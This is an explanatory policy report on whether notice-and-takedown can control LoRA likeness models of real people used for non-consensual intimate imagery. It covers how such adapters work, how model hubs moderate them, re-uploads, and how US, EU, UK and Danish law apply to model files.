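# Would notice-and-takedown work for AI models fine-tuned to reproduce real people?

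## How a model of a real person is made, shared and reported

A likeness model is a model file fine-tuned to make a generator reproduce one identifiable real person's face, body or voice. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of new examples, in this case photographs or recordings of that person. People share these files on model hubs, websites where users upload, search for and download models. The best known are Hugging Face, a general repository for machine learning, and Civitai, a site for image generation. Some likeness models are used for satire or fandom, and many are used to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person, authentic or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent.

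Notice-and-takedown is a rule under which a host must remove material that someone has reported, or risk liability for it. The US Congress put an early version into copyright law in 1998, with songs, films and photographs in mind. Likeness models differ from these works. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) argue that a hosted model is both content and a tool, because it holds information about its subject and can produce unlimited new material. Deleting a likeness model from a host doesn't remove the pictures already made with it or the copies people have downloaded. Whether notice-and-takedown can control the spread of these models therefore depends a good deal on what the files contain and what they can do.

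### What the file contains

Most of the image generators on these hubs are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer each step. In much of the computation, a layer multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a large grid of learned weights, W. A checkpoint is a file that holds all of a model's weights, and a base model is the general-purpose generator that a fine-tuned file modifies.

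Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new version is a checkpoint as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way, which they designed for language models and which hobbyists later took up for pictures. The base weights W stay frozen. Beside them the method places two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product to the result, so that the layer computes

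h = Wx + BAx.

If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The user sets r, the rank, to a low number. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. Training then adjusts only A and B. A LoRA adapter is the file that stores the finished A and B for each altered layer.

A matrix of 1,280 by 1,280 holds 1,638,400 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 16 × 1,280 = 20,480 numbers, so together they hold 40,960, or 2.5% of the original. At two bytes a number, they take up about 82 kilobytes instead of 3.3 megabytes. A generator has many such matrices, so a whole adapter is larger than this. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". Their experiments on GPT-3, a large language model, supported this, finding that a rank of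 one or two was enough where the full rank was 12,288.

The same algebra explains why a moderator who loads an adapter and types an ordinary prompt may see little or nothing of the person it reproduces. An input can affect the added term only through the rows of A. If x is perpendicular to all 16 rows, then Ax is zero and the layer gives the base model's answer. In the example, at least 1,264 of the 1,280 independent directions of input have this property. Real inputs are seldom exactly perpendicular, so they differ in how strongly they affect the added term. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, start from this fact when they try to work out what an unlabelled adapter depicts. Uploaders usually publish a trigger word, which brings out the subject when a user puts it in the prompt. According to *What Lurks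 Within?* (2025), a large portion of the trigger words on Civitai are not English words.

The adapter file for a likeness model is small and quick to copy. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, the part that had to be stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One of the thirty most downloaded adapters on Civitai in January 2025, for a pose rather than a person, had a listed size of one megabyte in its title. An adapter works only with a compatible base model, because it records a difference from one particular base. This is little obstacle, since one copy of the base serves any number of adapters, and a user who already has the base on a home computer needs only the small file. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take 354 gigabytes in LoRA form, compared with 35 terabytes as full checkpoints.

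A user can also add BA to W permanently and save the sum as a full checkpoint. The checkpoint then contains the likeness, so there is no separate adapter to report. This form is less common on Civitai. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted the assets on the site up to January 2025 and found that 94% were adapters of some kind and about 4% were checkpoints.

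### What it takes to make one

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) is the usual source for what it takes to make a likeness model: as few as 20 photographs, around 15 minutes, and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is at the upper end of what consumers buy. Hawkins and colleagues trained no likeness models and, for ethical reasons, generated no pictures with existing ones. They took the number of photographs from uploaders' own descriptions and from guidance on Civitai, which recommends 20 to 30 images for the Flux base model. They took the time and memory from online tutorials, one of which advertises the 15 minutes. Some of the most popular models were reportedly trained on about 200 images. So the figures describe the low end of what practitioners say they do, and don't show how good the resulting models are. Even if the true requirements were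 several times higher, a hobbyist could meet them, and 20 photographs is fewer than many private people have posted of themselves.

Each training picture also needs a caption. Wagner and Cetinic found that most people use automatic tagging software for this, and that the most common taggers take their vocabulary from an anime image board with many sexual terms. Among the models of real people for which they could determine this, 42.6% contained such tags. An adapter may therefore tend to produce sexual output even if the uploader didn't intend it, which complicates any rule based on a model's intended purpose.

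Voice models are trained on recordings instead of photographs. With one common type, a user supplies speech or singing and gets the same performance back in the target's voice, even if the words never occurred in the training recordings. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently did this for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping; Gorwa and Veale infer from the disabled page that it used an open-source framework for converting singing. Language models can also be fine-tuned on a person's writing, and LoRA was originally invented for them, but a chatbot that imitates a named person is often a written instruction to an unmodified model. In that case, there is a page to report but no model file. Gorwa and Veale leave services built on such instructions out of their study of model hubs because users of those services don't upload models.

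### What a hub page shows

Someone who finds a likeness model first sees its model card, a page with the uploader's description, tags and sample images. On Civitai, the record behind this page is more detailed. Wagner and Cetinic list an ID number for the model and for each version, the upload date, the download count, the required base model, and a "person of interest" flag for models of real people. The record also includes a hash, a short code computed from the file. Identical files have the same hash, and almost any change to a file changes it. The person's name is rarely among the tags and usually appears in the model's title, sometimes with characters swapped or disguised, and Wagner and Cetinic had to clean the titles with a program before they could match them to people.

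The uploader supplies nearly all of this information. Qiu and colleagues point out that moderation on the hubs relies heavily on the same descriptions, tags, trigger words and sample images, which become unreliable when disclosure is incomplete or misleading. The hash is an exception because software computes it from the file, but it identifies a file only to someone who already has the hash of a known copy.

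### From notice to re-upload

Before requesting a takedown, the person depicted, or somebody acting for them, has to learn that a model exists and find the page that offers it. This is harder than finding a picture, because a victim who comes across a fake image of herself cannot directly tell which file produced it. A name in the title helps, but 404 Media, a technology news site, found that models deleted by Civitai had been reuploaded to Hugging Face under generic titles that did not show whom they depicted. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of an actress. The model's file name did not mention pornography, but the files stored around it made the purpose clear.

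The complainant must then usually show who they are, because a host that acted on anybody's word would let strangers delete each other's work. Fanvue, a subscription site for creators that hosts pictures and not models, accepts requests from the person depicted or an authorised representative. Its *Non-consensual Intimate Image Takedown Policy* defines a representative as a parent, guardian, attorney or other person with express authority. Google runs a complaint process for likenesses that other people have made with its Gemini app. Complainants must have a personal account, be at least 18 and live in a region where Google offers verification by selfie, and they must use a separate form to request removal. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, has instead recommended letting users name trusted friends or relatives who can report such material on their behalf.

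The notice can be short. To report a model on Hugging Face, a user opens a menu on the model's page, picks a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and writes a description, according to the site's *Moderation*. The site then opens a public discussion. Someone who reports a sexual model of herself must therefore complain in view of the uploader and everyone else who visits the page, though the process is sensible enough for reporting a broken file. When Hawkins and colleagues studied Civitai, it had a separate channel through which people could ask for the removal of their likeness.

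Hosts have the most trouble with models at the review stage. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a moderator might look at: what the uploader intended, what people have done with the model, and what it could do. They compare these to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to check, because the model card often reveals it. Actual misuse happens on other people's computers, where the host can't see it. The listing may not reveal what a model can do, because a model of a person's face with innocuous sample pictures may produce NCII as readily as one with a lurid title.

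A host may also decide on grounds that have little to do with likeness. Hugging Face said it removed the Xi Jinping model because the licence of some underlying software forbade political use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a Hugging Face co-founder also cited a rule against impersonation without consent, and that models doing essentially the same for Joe Biden, then US president, stayed up.

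If the host accepts the notice, it removes the file or blocks access to it, but this doesn't delete copies on users' own machines. A host can also take milder measures. When a language model trained on posts from a notorious message board caused an outcry in 2022, the chief executive of Hugging Face first proposed keeping it online with more disclaimers and without the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. The staff later blocked it entirely. Hugging Face also publishes takedown notices that it receives, so outsiders can check some of the requests.

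An uploader can contest a removal by sending the host a formal reply called a counter-notice, and if the reply is valid, the host should restore the file. The procedure comes from US copyright law, and EU law has a complaint system with a similar purpose. Gorwa and Veale recount a case that shows why contesting removals can be useful. In October 2020 the code-hosting site GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a notice from the American recording industry's trade association. Following protests and legal advice, GitHub restored it and set up a one-million-dollar fund to help other developers defend themselves. But US copyright law requires uploaders to identify themselves in a counter-notice, and Gorwa and Veale note that anonymous users may prefer losing the file to risking a lawsuit. Someone who uploads a likeness model in bad faith will probably stay silent,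 but so may the author of a lawful parody, so a lack of counter-notices is poor evidence that a host's removals were correct.

In the last step, the original uploader or someone else uploads the removed model again, to the same hub or a different one. 404 Media could recognise the relabelled files on Hugging Face because Wagner and Cetinic had supplied a spreadsheet of deleted Civitai models and their hashes. Mirror archives also index or store copies of models removed from other hubs. An ordinary notice-and-takedown system treats each reappearance as a new upload, so the complainant has to start again by searching for it.

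### Staydown and bans

Staydown, which is often called takedown, is a duty to keep removed material from being uploaded again, usually by matching fingerprints such as hashes. Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026) combines the two. The site undertakes to remove reported content within 48 hours of a valid request (takedown) and to take reasonable steps against re-uploads and substantially similar copies (staydown). After the first notice, staydown shifts the job of watching for new copies from the victim to the host. How well a host can do this for model files depends on how it matches them, since an exact hash will miss a file that someone has altered even slightly.

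In May 2025 Civitai stopped accepting any model designed to reproduce a real person. The reasons included pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Under such a ban, a host can remove a model without receiving a notice or deciding whether the model is harmful or its subject consented. But the host still has to find the models, and if it doesn't look for them, it has to wait for reports. Hugging Face's content policy already prohibited "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented" when Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 likeness models there in December 2024. They concluded that enforcement appeared to be reactive, so in practice the ban seems to have worked much like notice-and-takedown.

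### Six tests of "working"

People who disagree about whether takedown works often mean different things by "works". A host may answer every notice within a day and still leave victims no better off. There are six tests here, and a system can pass some and fail the rest.

1. Coverage: does the rule reach the model? Before its ban Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models of them, so Hawkins and colleagues found that a model with decent sample images broke no rule, whatever it was for.
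2. Findability: can the person depicted, or someone acting for them, discover the file and identify it well enough to report it?
3. Removal: does the host take the file down after a valid notice, and how soon? Leaving up material that a valid notice has identified is under-removal.
4. Persistence: does the file stay down, on that hub and elsewhere?
5. Accuracy: does the host spare what it should spare? Taking down material that is lawful and within the host's rules is over-removal, and a model made with its subject's consent is the obvious example.
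6. Effect on harm: do fewer people suffer abuse, or less of it, because the file is gone?

The sixth test matters most and is the hardest to apply, because nobody can count the images that people make privately with a downloaded adapter. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) considers Civitai's ban and observes that it is difficult to tell whether such a policy has any effect downstream without a shared database that tracks models, apps and distribution sites over time. Abusers may also use other tools. According to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), the research group AI Forensics reported in July 2026 that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face would produce a fake nude from a photograph without the user having to bypass any safeguard. These editors need only a photograph of the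 person, not a likeness model. On 30 July, a US senator wrote to Hugging Face to ask what it would do about reports of such abuse, and quoted the company's own consent rule, in a letter published on the Joint Economic Committee's website (2026). A takedown system could pass the first five tests for likeness models while abusers moved to these editors.

### The case for and the case against

The argument for notice-and-takedown is that it takes little work, is precise and leaves the hubs open. A host has to inspect only the models that someone has complained about. Inspecting every upload would have meant checking over a million models on Hugging Face by the end of 2024. The person who complains often knows the decisive fact, that she never consented. Because an adapter is a separate file, removing it does not affect users of the base model or of any other adapter, whereas restricting base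 models would affect artists and researchers who have done no harm. Uploaders who have consent, or a claim to satire, keep their work up unless someone objects, and can respond if someone does. A removal can be useful even if copies remain. Hubs offer search, sample pictures, download counts and, on some sites, a way to run the model without downloading it. Losing these makes a model harder for a casual user to find and use, even if a determined one still has a copy. Defenders can add that a small core of prolific uploaders accounts for many of the models, so a few well-founded notices may lead a host to accounts worth closing.

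One argument against notice-and-takedown is that it leaves copies in circulation. Wagner and Cetinic stress that removing a model does not undo earlier downloads, and that adapters can remain on users' computers, pass through private channels or turn up on other platforms. Even if every copy vanished, someone could make a new one from 20 photographs in perhaps a quarter of an hour. The system also leaves the work to the person it is supposed to protect. Ding and colleagues make this complaint about the US federal law on intimate images. They say victims must find the abusive material and get it removed, which takes an emotional and physical toll, "only to see more images appear again in the future". With models, the victim must also understand what a model hub is and look through pages of sexual material for her own name, which may not be there. She can report only what she can find, so files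 shared privately or under titles that mean nothing to outsiders go unreported.

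## What the law lets a person demand of a model hub

Suppose a man trains an adapter on 20 holiday photographs of a former classmate, a woman who is not famous. He uploads it to a model hub under her name, with no sample images and nothing sexual on the model card. She finds it and wants it removed. If the law lets her send a notice only about images, she has nothing on the page to report. If she can send one about the model file, the hub has to decide what to do with the file.

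The US federal law now in force covers pictures, and a bill that would cover model files has stalled in the Senate. EU data-protection law probably covers model files already, though it wasn't written with adapters in mind. The hubs' own rules contain the broadest prohibitions, but the person a model reproduces has no right to enforce them.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main US federal law on NCII is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images in certain circumstances. It also creates duties for platforms, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The person depicted, or someone she authorises, can notify a "covered platform" of an "intimate visual depiction" that appears there without her consent. She must sign the notice, say where the depiction is, state in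 good faith that she did not consent, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the depiction and must make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies". The FTC began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

So a notice under the Act has to identify a depiction. The Act takes its definition of a depiction from a 2022 statute, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* in the US Code. The definition covers a visual depiction that shows an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or shows the person in sexual activity. That statute takes its meaning of "visual depiction" from *Definitions for chapter*, part of the federal law on child sexual abuse material, which includes stored data "which is capable of conversion into a visual image".

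This phrase provides the best textual argument that the Act covers weights. An adapter is stored data, and a user who loads it onto a base model and types a prompt gets a picture of the woman. A JPEG of a nude is also just numbers until software decodes it, and nobody doubts that it counts as a depiction.

The argument probably fails, because the rest of the wording doesn't fit a model file. A JPEG decodes to the same picture every time, so one can say what it depicts, but an adapter gives a different picture for each prompt and each sample of random noise, and many of the pictures will show the woman clothed. A file that could be used to make a nude picture does not yet depict anyone nude. The Act also defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate depiction made by technological means that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one, and nobody can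 view an adapter in this way. The broad reading would also cover too much. A base model that can produce a nude of an actress from her name alone is stored data with the same capability, so she could demand that a hub delete the whole generator within 48 hours. Congress added the phrase about stored data in 1996 and extended it to transmitted data in 2008, long before such generators existed. A court might be more receptive if an adapter, unlike the one in the example, produced nudes of one person whatever the prompt, since its output would then be nearly fixed.

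Sample images are easier to get removed. If an uploader illustrates a model with a synthetic nude of an identifiable woman, she can report the picture. She doesn't have to show that it would pass for a real photograph, because that test is part of the crime of publishing a digital forgery, not of the removal rules. But the hub can comply by deleting the picture and leaving the model available for download on the same page.

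Some hubs also let visitors run a model on the site. If a visitor generates a nude of a real person and posts it in a public gallery, the victim can report it like any other picture. If the site shows the picture only to the visitor who asked for it, it is doubtful that anyone has "published" it, and the victim will not know that it exists or where it is. The Act has no procedure for reporting a site's ability to generate such pictures.

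It is unclear whether model hubs are covered platforms. The definition includes a website that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". The Act gives messages, videos, images, games and audio files as examples of such content. It does not mention software or model files, but it introduces the examples with "including", which suggests that the list is not exhaustive. Civitai, where users post pictures as well as models, fits the definition better than Hugging Face, which is mainly a repository. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, think that the test applies to each service rather than to a whole company, and say it is unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". On their reading, a hub's picture gallery could be covered even if its model repository were not. The definition also includes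 sites that host or make available NCII in the regular course of business.

The man who uploads the adapter commits no crime under the Act, because he has not published a depiction. If he later publishes a realistic nude made with it, he may face up to two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor. If he is convicted, the court must also order him to forfeit property he used to commit the crime, which could include the computer that holds the adapter. The forfeiture rule is the only part of the Act that clearly applies to a model file, and it would not affect the copy on the hub.

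The FTC's first steps under the Act concerned pictures too. Before the deadline, its chairman reminded 15 companies of their duties. They included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit and X, but no dedicated model hub. On 20 May 2026 the agency sent warnings to 12 websites that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reported that the FTC did not name them. In its template for these letters, the FTC mainly alleges that the site has failed to give people a way to request the removal of intimate depictions "appearing on the platform". It does not allege that offering the tool is itself unlawful. A nudify site could answer the main allegation by adding a removal form and keep selling its service. The FTC's guide for businesses likewise refers to photos and videos throughout. It advises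 platforms to give each request a tracking number and to consider using hashes to stop removed images from reappearing.

A hub that removes a model after a notice about its sample pictures faces little legal risk under the Act. The Act protects platforms from liability for removing, in good faith, material reported as NCII, even if the material turns out to be lawful. It is unclear whether this protection covers the model behind the picture, but a hub can usually rely on its own terms of use to remove the model. The Act gives uploaders no counter-notice procedure and contains no specific penalty for false requests.

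### The NO FAKES Act

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), a US Senate bill, would go much further. It would give every individual, famous or not, a property right in their voice and visual likeness. Part of the bill would make people liable for publishing an unauthorised "digital replica", a newly created and highly realistic representation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The replica has to be embodied in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission, so an adapter doesn't qualify.

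A second form of liability concerns tools. It would apply to anyone who makes available to the public a "product or service" that meets at least one of these descriptions:

- it is primarily designed to produce digital replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from producing such replicas;
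- the distributor, or someone acting in concert with the distributor, promotes it as designed to produce them.

The classmate's adapter fits the first description almost exactly. It exists to reproduce one woman, its title names her, and she did not agree. This part of the bill doesn't require the output to be sexual. The bill doesn't define "product or service", and an uploader could argue that a free file from a hobbyist is neither. But it sets damages of $5,000 "per product or service" for individuals, separately from the amounts for companies, which suggests that the sponsors were not thinking only of businesses.

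It is harder to tell whether the bill covers other likeness models. If an uploader disguises or omits the subject's name, it is unclear whether the design of the file is enough to make the person "specifically identified" or whether the description has to identify them. If someone merges a likeness into a full checkpoint that also does many other things, the result may not be "primarily designed" to reproduce anyone. An adapter that draws a person only as an anime character does not produce anything "highly realistic". The bill expressly protects distributors of products that can produce replicas but don't meet any of the descriptions above. This protection would cover ordinary base models and, on most readings, the image editors that can undress anyone in a photograph.

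Under the bill, a notice must identify the person concerned and either the material that embodies a replica or the product or service, with enough information to find it. If the bill became law, the woman in the example could therefore name the adapter in her notice, without providing sample images. To keep its protection from liability, the hub would have to remove the file "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", rather than within a fixed limit of 48 hours.

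She would get much less help if someone uploaded the adapter again. The bill contains a staydown duty, under which some services must remove later uploads that match the digital fingerprint of a reported item. But the duty applies to copies of "the work embodying" an unauthorised replica. Products and services are included in the removal clause but not in the fingerprint clause. The bill also says that services need not monitor for replicas beyond these express duties. So a hub might have to block a second upload of a fake photograph, but might not have to remove a second upload of the adapter until it received a new notice, even if the file were identical.

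A hub's duties would also depend on how the bill classifies it. The main category is a website that "predominantly provides public access to user uploaded material", which the bill describes as "a video, image, audio file, or other similar material". If an adapter counts as similar material, a hub belongs in this category and must register an agent to receive notices. If not, the hub may fall into a residual category that covers cloud storage, website hosting and other services, but only if it chooses to register an agent. Services in the residual category have no fingerprinting duty but must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat violators. That policy might achieve more against likeness models, because so many of them come from a few prolific uploaders. A hub in neither category would be liable only if it knew what a file was or deliberately avoided knowing, and could escape liability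 by removing the file promptly once it knew.

A site loses its status as an online service if its "primary function" is to distribute unauthorised likeness tools. A mirror archive devoted to likeness models would lose the status, but a general hub would keep it even if it held thousands of them, because they would be a small part of its collection. The archive's operator could still try to use the rule for those who are not online services, by removing each file on learning what it was, but that defence is weak if the operator collected the files because of what they do.

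#### Counter-notices and exceptions

An uploader who contested a removal would have to sign a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. This is much more demanding than the copyright procedure. Donaldson (2026), a lawyer, writes in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the platform restores the content if nobody sues within 14 days. The bill's text is less favourable to uploaders. It sets the 14-day wait for a platform that "opts to" restore the material, which seems to leave the choice to the platform.

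The drafting here also fits model files badly. The uploader must assert that the material is not a digital replica, that its use is authorised, or that an exception or other defence applies. Every adapter uploader could truthfully assert the first, since an adapter is never a digital replica, but that would not answer a complaint that the file is an unlawful product. The penalties for false notices have a similar gap. They cover knowingly false claims that material is an unauthorised replica, that no exception applies, or that the sender has authority to act for the person depicted, but they do not mention false claims that a file is an unlawful product. Where the penalties apply, they are $25,000 per notice or counter-notice, or actual damages and legal costs if those are higher.

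The exceptions protect news, documentary, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. They all depend on how someone uses "the applicable digital replica". This works for a satirical video, which a reviewer can watch and judge. But one person might use an adapter trained to reproduce a politician for satire and another might use it for pornography, and the hub has neither result to review when it receives the notice. A satirist who publishes only the video is therefore much safer than one who also shares the adapter.

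The person depicted could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the hub to hand over any information it has on the uploader's identity. A disclaimer on the model card saying that the model is unauthorised or that its output is AI-generated would not protect the uploader from liability.

#### Where the bill stands

The bill is not law. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts the version introduced on 20 May 2026 as the fourth in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, though Donaldson notes that some senators worried about its effect on legitimate speech. On 30 September its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected on free-speech grounds, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate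 floor* (2026), citing Politico. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and offered to keep working on it. The House Judiciary Committee had not acted on the companion bill when Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* discussed its prospects and noted that intellectual property bills have sometimes passed as part of large year-end packages. If enacted, the law would take effect 180 days later.

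In the meantime, state law provides some of the same protection. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 allows lawsuits over tools whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. The Senate bill would preserve claims of this kind that existed on 2 January 2025. But suing in one state is slower and more expensive than sending a takedown notice.

### Copyright notices and Section 230

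US copyright law already has a working notice procedure, and hubs follow it. The complainant identifies the copyrighted work and the infringing material, and declares under penalty of perjury that she is authorised to act for the owner. But a woman whose likeness a model reproduces may not own the photographs used to train it, because copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture. She owns the copyright in her selfies, while her friends own it in the holiday pictures they took of her and a professional photographer usually owns it in a portrait. A friend could send the notice or transfer the copyright to her. If she falsely claims to own the copyright, she risks liability for misrepresentation. She also has to know which photographs the uploader used, and the model card doesn't have to show them.

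Even the right owner then has to argue that the adapter itself infringes. Copying the photographs for training may have been an infringement, but the notice concerns the file on the hub. US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. The US Copyright Office said in its 2025 report on AI training that the question of whether weights are a copy can arise when a model has retained substantial protected expression from a work. So the claim depends on whether the adapter can reproduce a particular photograph, not on how well it reproduces the woman's face, because nobody owns copyright in a face. An adapter trained on 20 pictures may be more likely to memorise one of them than a base model trained on billions, but the owner would have to show that this particular adapter had done so.

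European courts have disagreed on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs used to train it. A week later a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. Both were first-instance decisions, and they conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence that the models could output the lyrics.

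A hub may comply even with a weak copyright notice to keep its protection from liability. So the woman can use copyright as a substitute, but she can't rely on it. It protects her only if she took the pictures or whoever took them cooperates, and it doesn't depend on whether she consented.

If the hub refuses, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act limits what she can do next. It bars US courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which defeats most privacy and defamation claims against hosts. Intellectual property law is an exception, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that includes state rights of publicity, which protect people against unauthorised use of their likeness. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal law, while the Third Circuit has let a state claim over a woman's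 photograph go ahead. The Senate bill would avoid the dispute by specifying that it counts as an intellectual property law. A hub that generates pictures on its own servers has a weaker claim to immunity than one that only stores files, because it may have helped to create the content. Section 230 also broadly protects hubs when they remove material, so it rarely prevents a hub from granting her request.

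### European law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts that offer services in the EU to accept electronic notices about illegal content from anyone. A notice should give the exact location of the content, explain why the content is illegal, and include a statement of good faith and, in most cases, the sender's name and email address. The host must decide on the notice in a timely, diligent and objective way. If a careful host could tell from the notice, without detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal, the host is treated as knowing about it and must act quickly or lose its protection from liability. If the host removes the content, it must give the uploader its reasons.

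The Digital Services Act defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or in relation to an activity. A model file is information, so a notice can name it. The Act does not itself make anything illegal, so the woman has to point to another law that the adapter breaks.

The law most likely to help her is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Regulators disagree about whether the weights of general-purpose models qualify. In 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. The matter is clearer for likeness models. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that a model designed to provide personal data about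 the people in its training set cannot count as anonymous. Its example was a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. An adapter that reproduces one woman's face does the same with images.

If the adapter is personal data, the man needs a legal basis for publishing it. He does not have her consent and would struggle to show that his interest in sharing it outweighs hers. The exemption for purely personal activities does not cover publishing to the whole internet. She can therefore demand erasure because the processing is unlawful, and the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, must normally answer within a month. If the controller has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that she wants copies erased. Few other rules in these regimes apply beyond the first host, though this one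 is no use against anonymous people with copies on their own machines.

It is less certain that she can also demand this of the hub, which could say that it only stores files for its users. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2025, in a case against the Romanian company Russmedia. Someone had placed an advertisement on its marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the marketplace was itself a controller of the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. It also required such operators to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. A model hub that organises, promotes and runs uploaded models partly resembles that marketplace, but the court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, and a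 non-sexual adapter may not contain sensitive data in the legal sense. The GDPR also has exceptions for freedom of expression, which would matter for an adapter of a politician but hardly at all for one of a private person.

#### The ban on nudifying systems

In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to add to the AI Act a prohibition aimed at AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent. It was due to apply from 2 December 2026. The prohibition covers sexual output, so the adapter in the example falls outside it unless there is evidence that the man made or offered it to produce such images.

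Even a sexual adapter may not be covered by the AI Act's prohibition, because the Act regulates "systems" and an adapter is only a component of a model. The Act treats the model itself as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A website that loads adapters and generates pictures for its visitors is much easier to call a system than a page that offers an adapter for download. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices, so an open licence would not exempt either one. Public authorities enforce the Act, and a victim can complain to them, but the Act does not give her a takedown procedure of her own. If the prohibition covered an adapter, she could cite it in a notice under the Digital Services Act.

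#### Britain and Denmark

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to have systems for swiftly removing illegal content once they learn of it. The Act defines content to include "data of any description", which is broad enough to cover a model file. But the duty applies only to content that amounts to a criminal offence. The relevant offences are sharing intimate images, whether real or fake, and, since February 2026, creating fake ones or asking someone else to, so the duty doesn't cover a non-sexual adapter. The woman could still use Britain's version of the GDPR to ask for erasure.

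British legislation also shows that a statute can name the tool directly. The government's Crime and Policing legislation defines an image generator for child sexual abuse material as any thing, including a program or information in electronic form, that someone has made or adapted for creating such images. This definition clearly covers model weights. The government also proposed to outlaw nudification tools for images of adults. Both measures depend on a sexual purpose, which an adapter trained only to reproduce a person's likeness may not show.

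In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending the country's copyright law to let people object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. The proposal covers private people as well as performers, and the imitation need not be sexual. But it concerns making the imitation available to the public. On the natural reading, an adapter posted without sample images is a means of making imitations, not an imitation itself. Denmark's approach therefore resembles the part of the NO FAKES Act that covers imitations, without the part that covers tools for making them.

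### The hubs' own rules

Civitai's ban on models of real people is broader than any statute discussed here. The woman would only have to show that the adapter depicts a real person, which is clear from its title.

Hugging Face's consent rule protects "the people represented" in content. Hawkins and colleagues treated the rule as covering likeness models. That reading is the more natural one on a site that hosts mostly models and datasets, though an uploader could argue that an adapter with no pictures doesn't represent anyone. Because the rule depends on consent, a model could stay if its subject had approved it.

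These rules are contracts between a hub and its users. The woman may have no account, and in general she cannot sue a hub for failing to enforce its own terms. The rules usually set no deadline, and a hub can easily change them, as Civitai did in 2025. The Digital Services Act gives the rules slightly more force in Europe, where a host that restricts content under its terms must do so diligently and objectively.

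The table follows the classmate's adapter through each regime.

| Regime | Can a notice name the model file? | The non-sexual adapter with no sample images |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US, in force) | Probably not; it can name intimate pictures | Not covered |
| NO FAKES Act (US, bill) | Yes, as a "product or service" | Probably covered; a re-upload would need a new notice |
| US copyright law (in force) | Yes, if the file infringes a copyright | Covered only if the photographs' owner complains and can show that the file contains a copy |
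| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (in force) | No notice procedure; she would have to sue | Arguably covered, but Section 230 may protect the hub |
| Digital Services Act (EU, in force) | Yes, if another law makes the file illegal | Covered if it breaches the GDPR |
| GDPR (EU, in force) | Yes, through a request for erasure | Probably covered; the hub's own responsibility is less certain |
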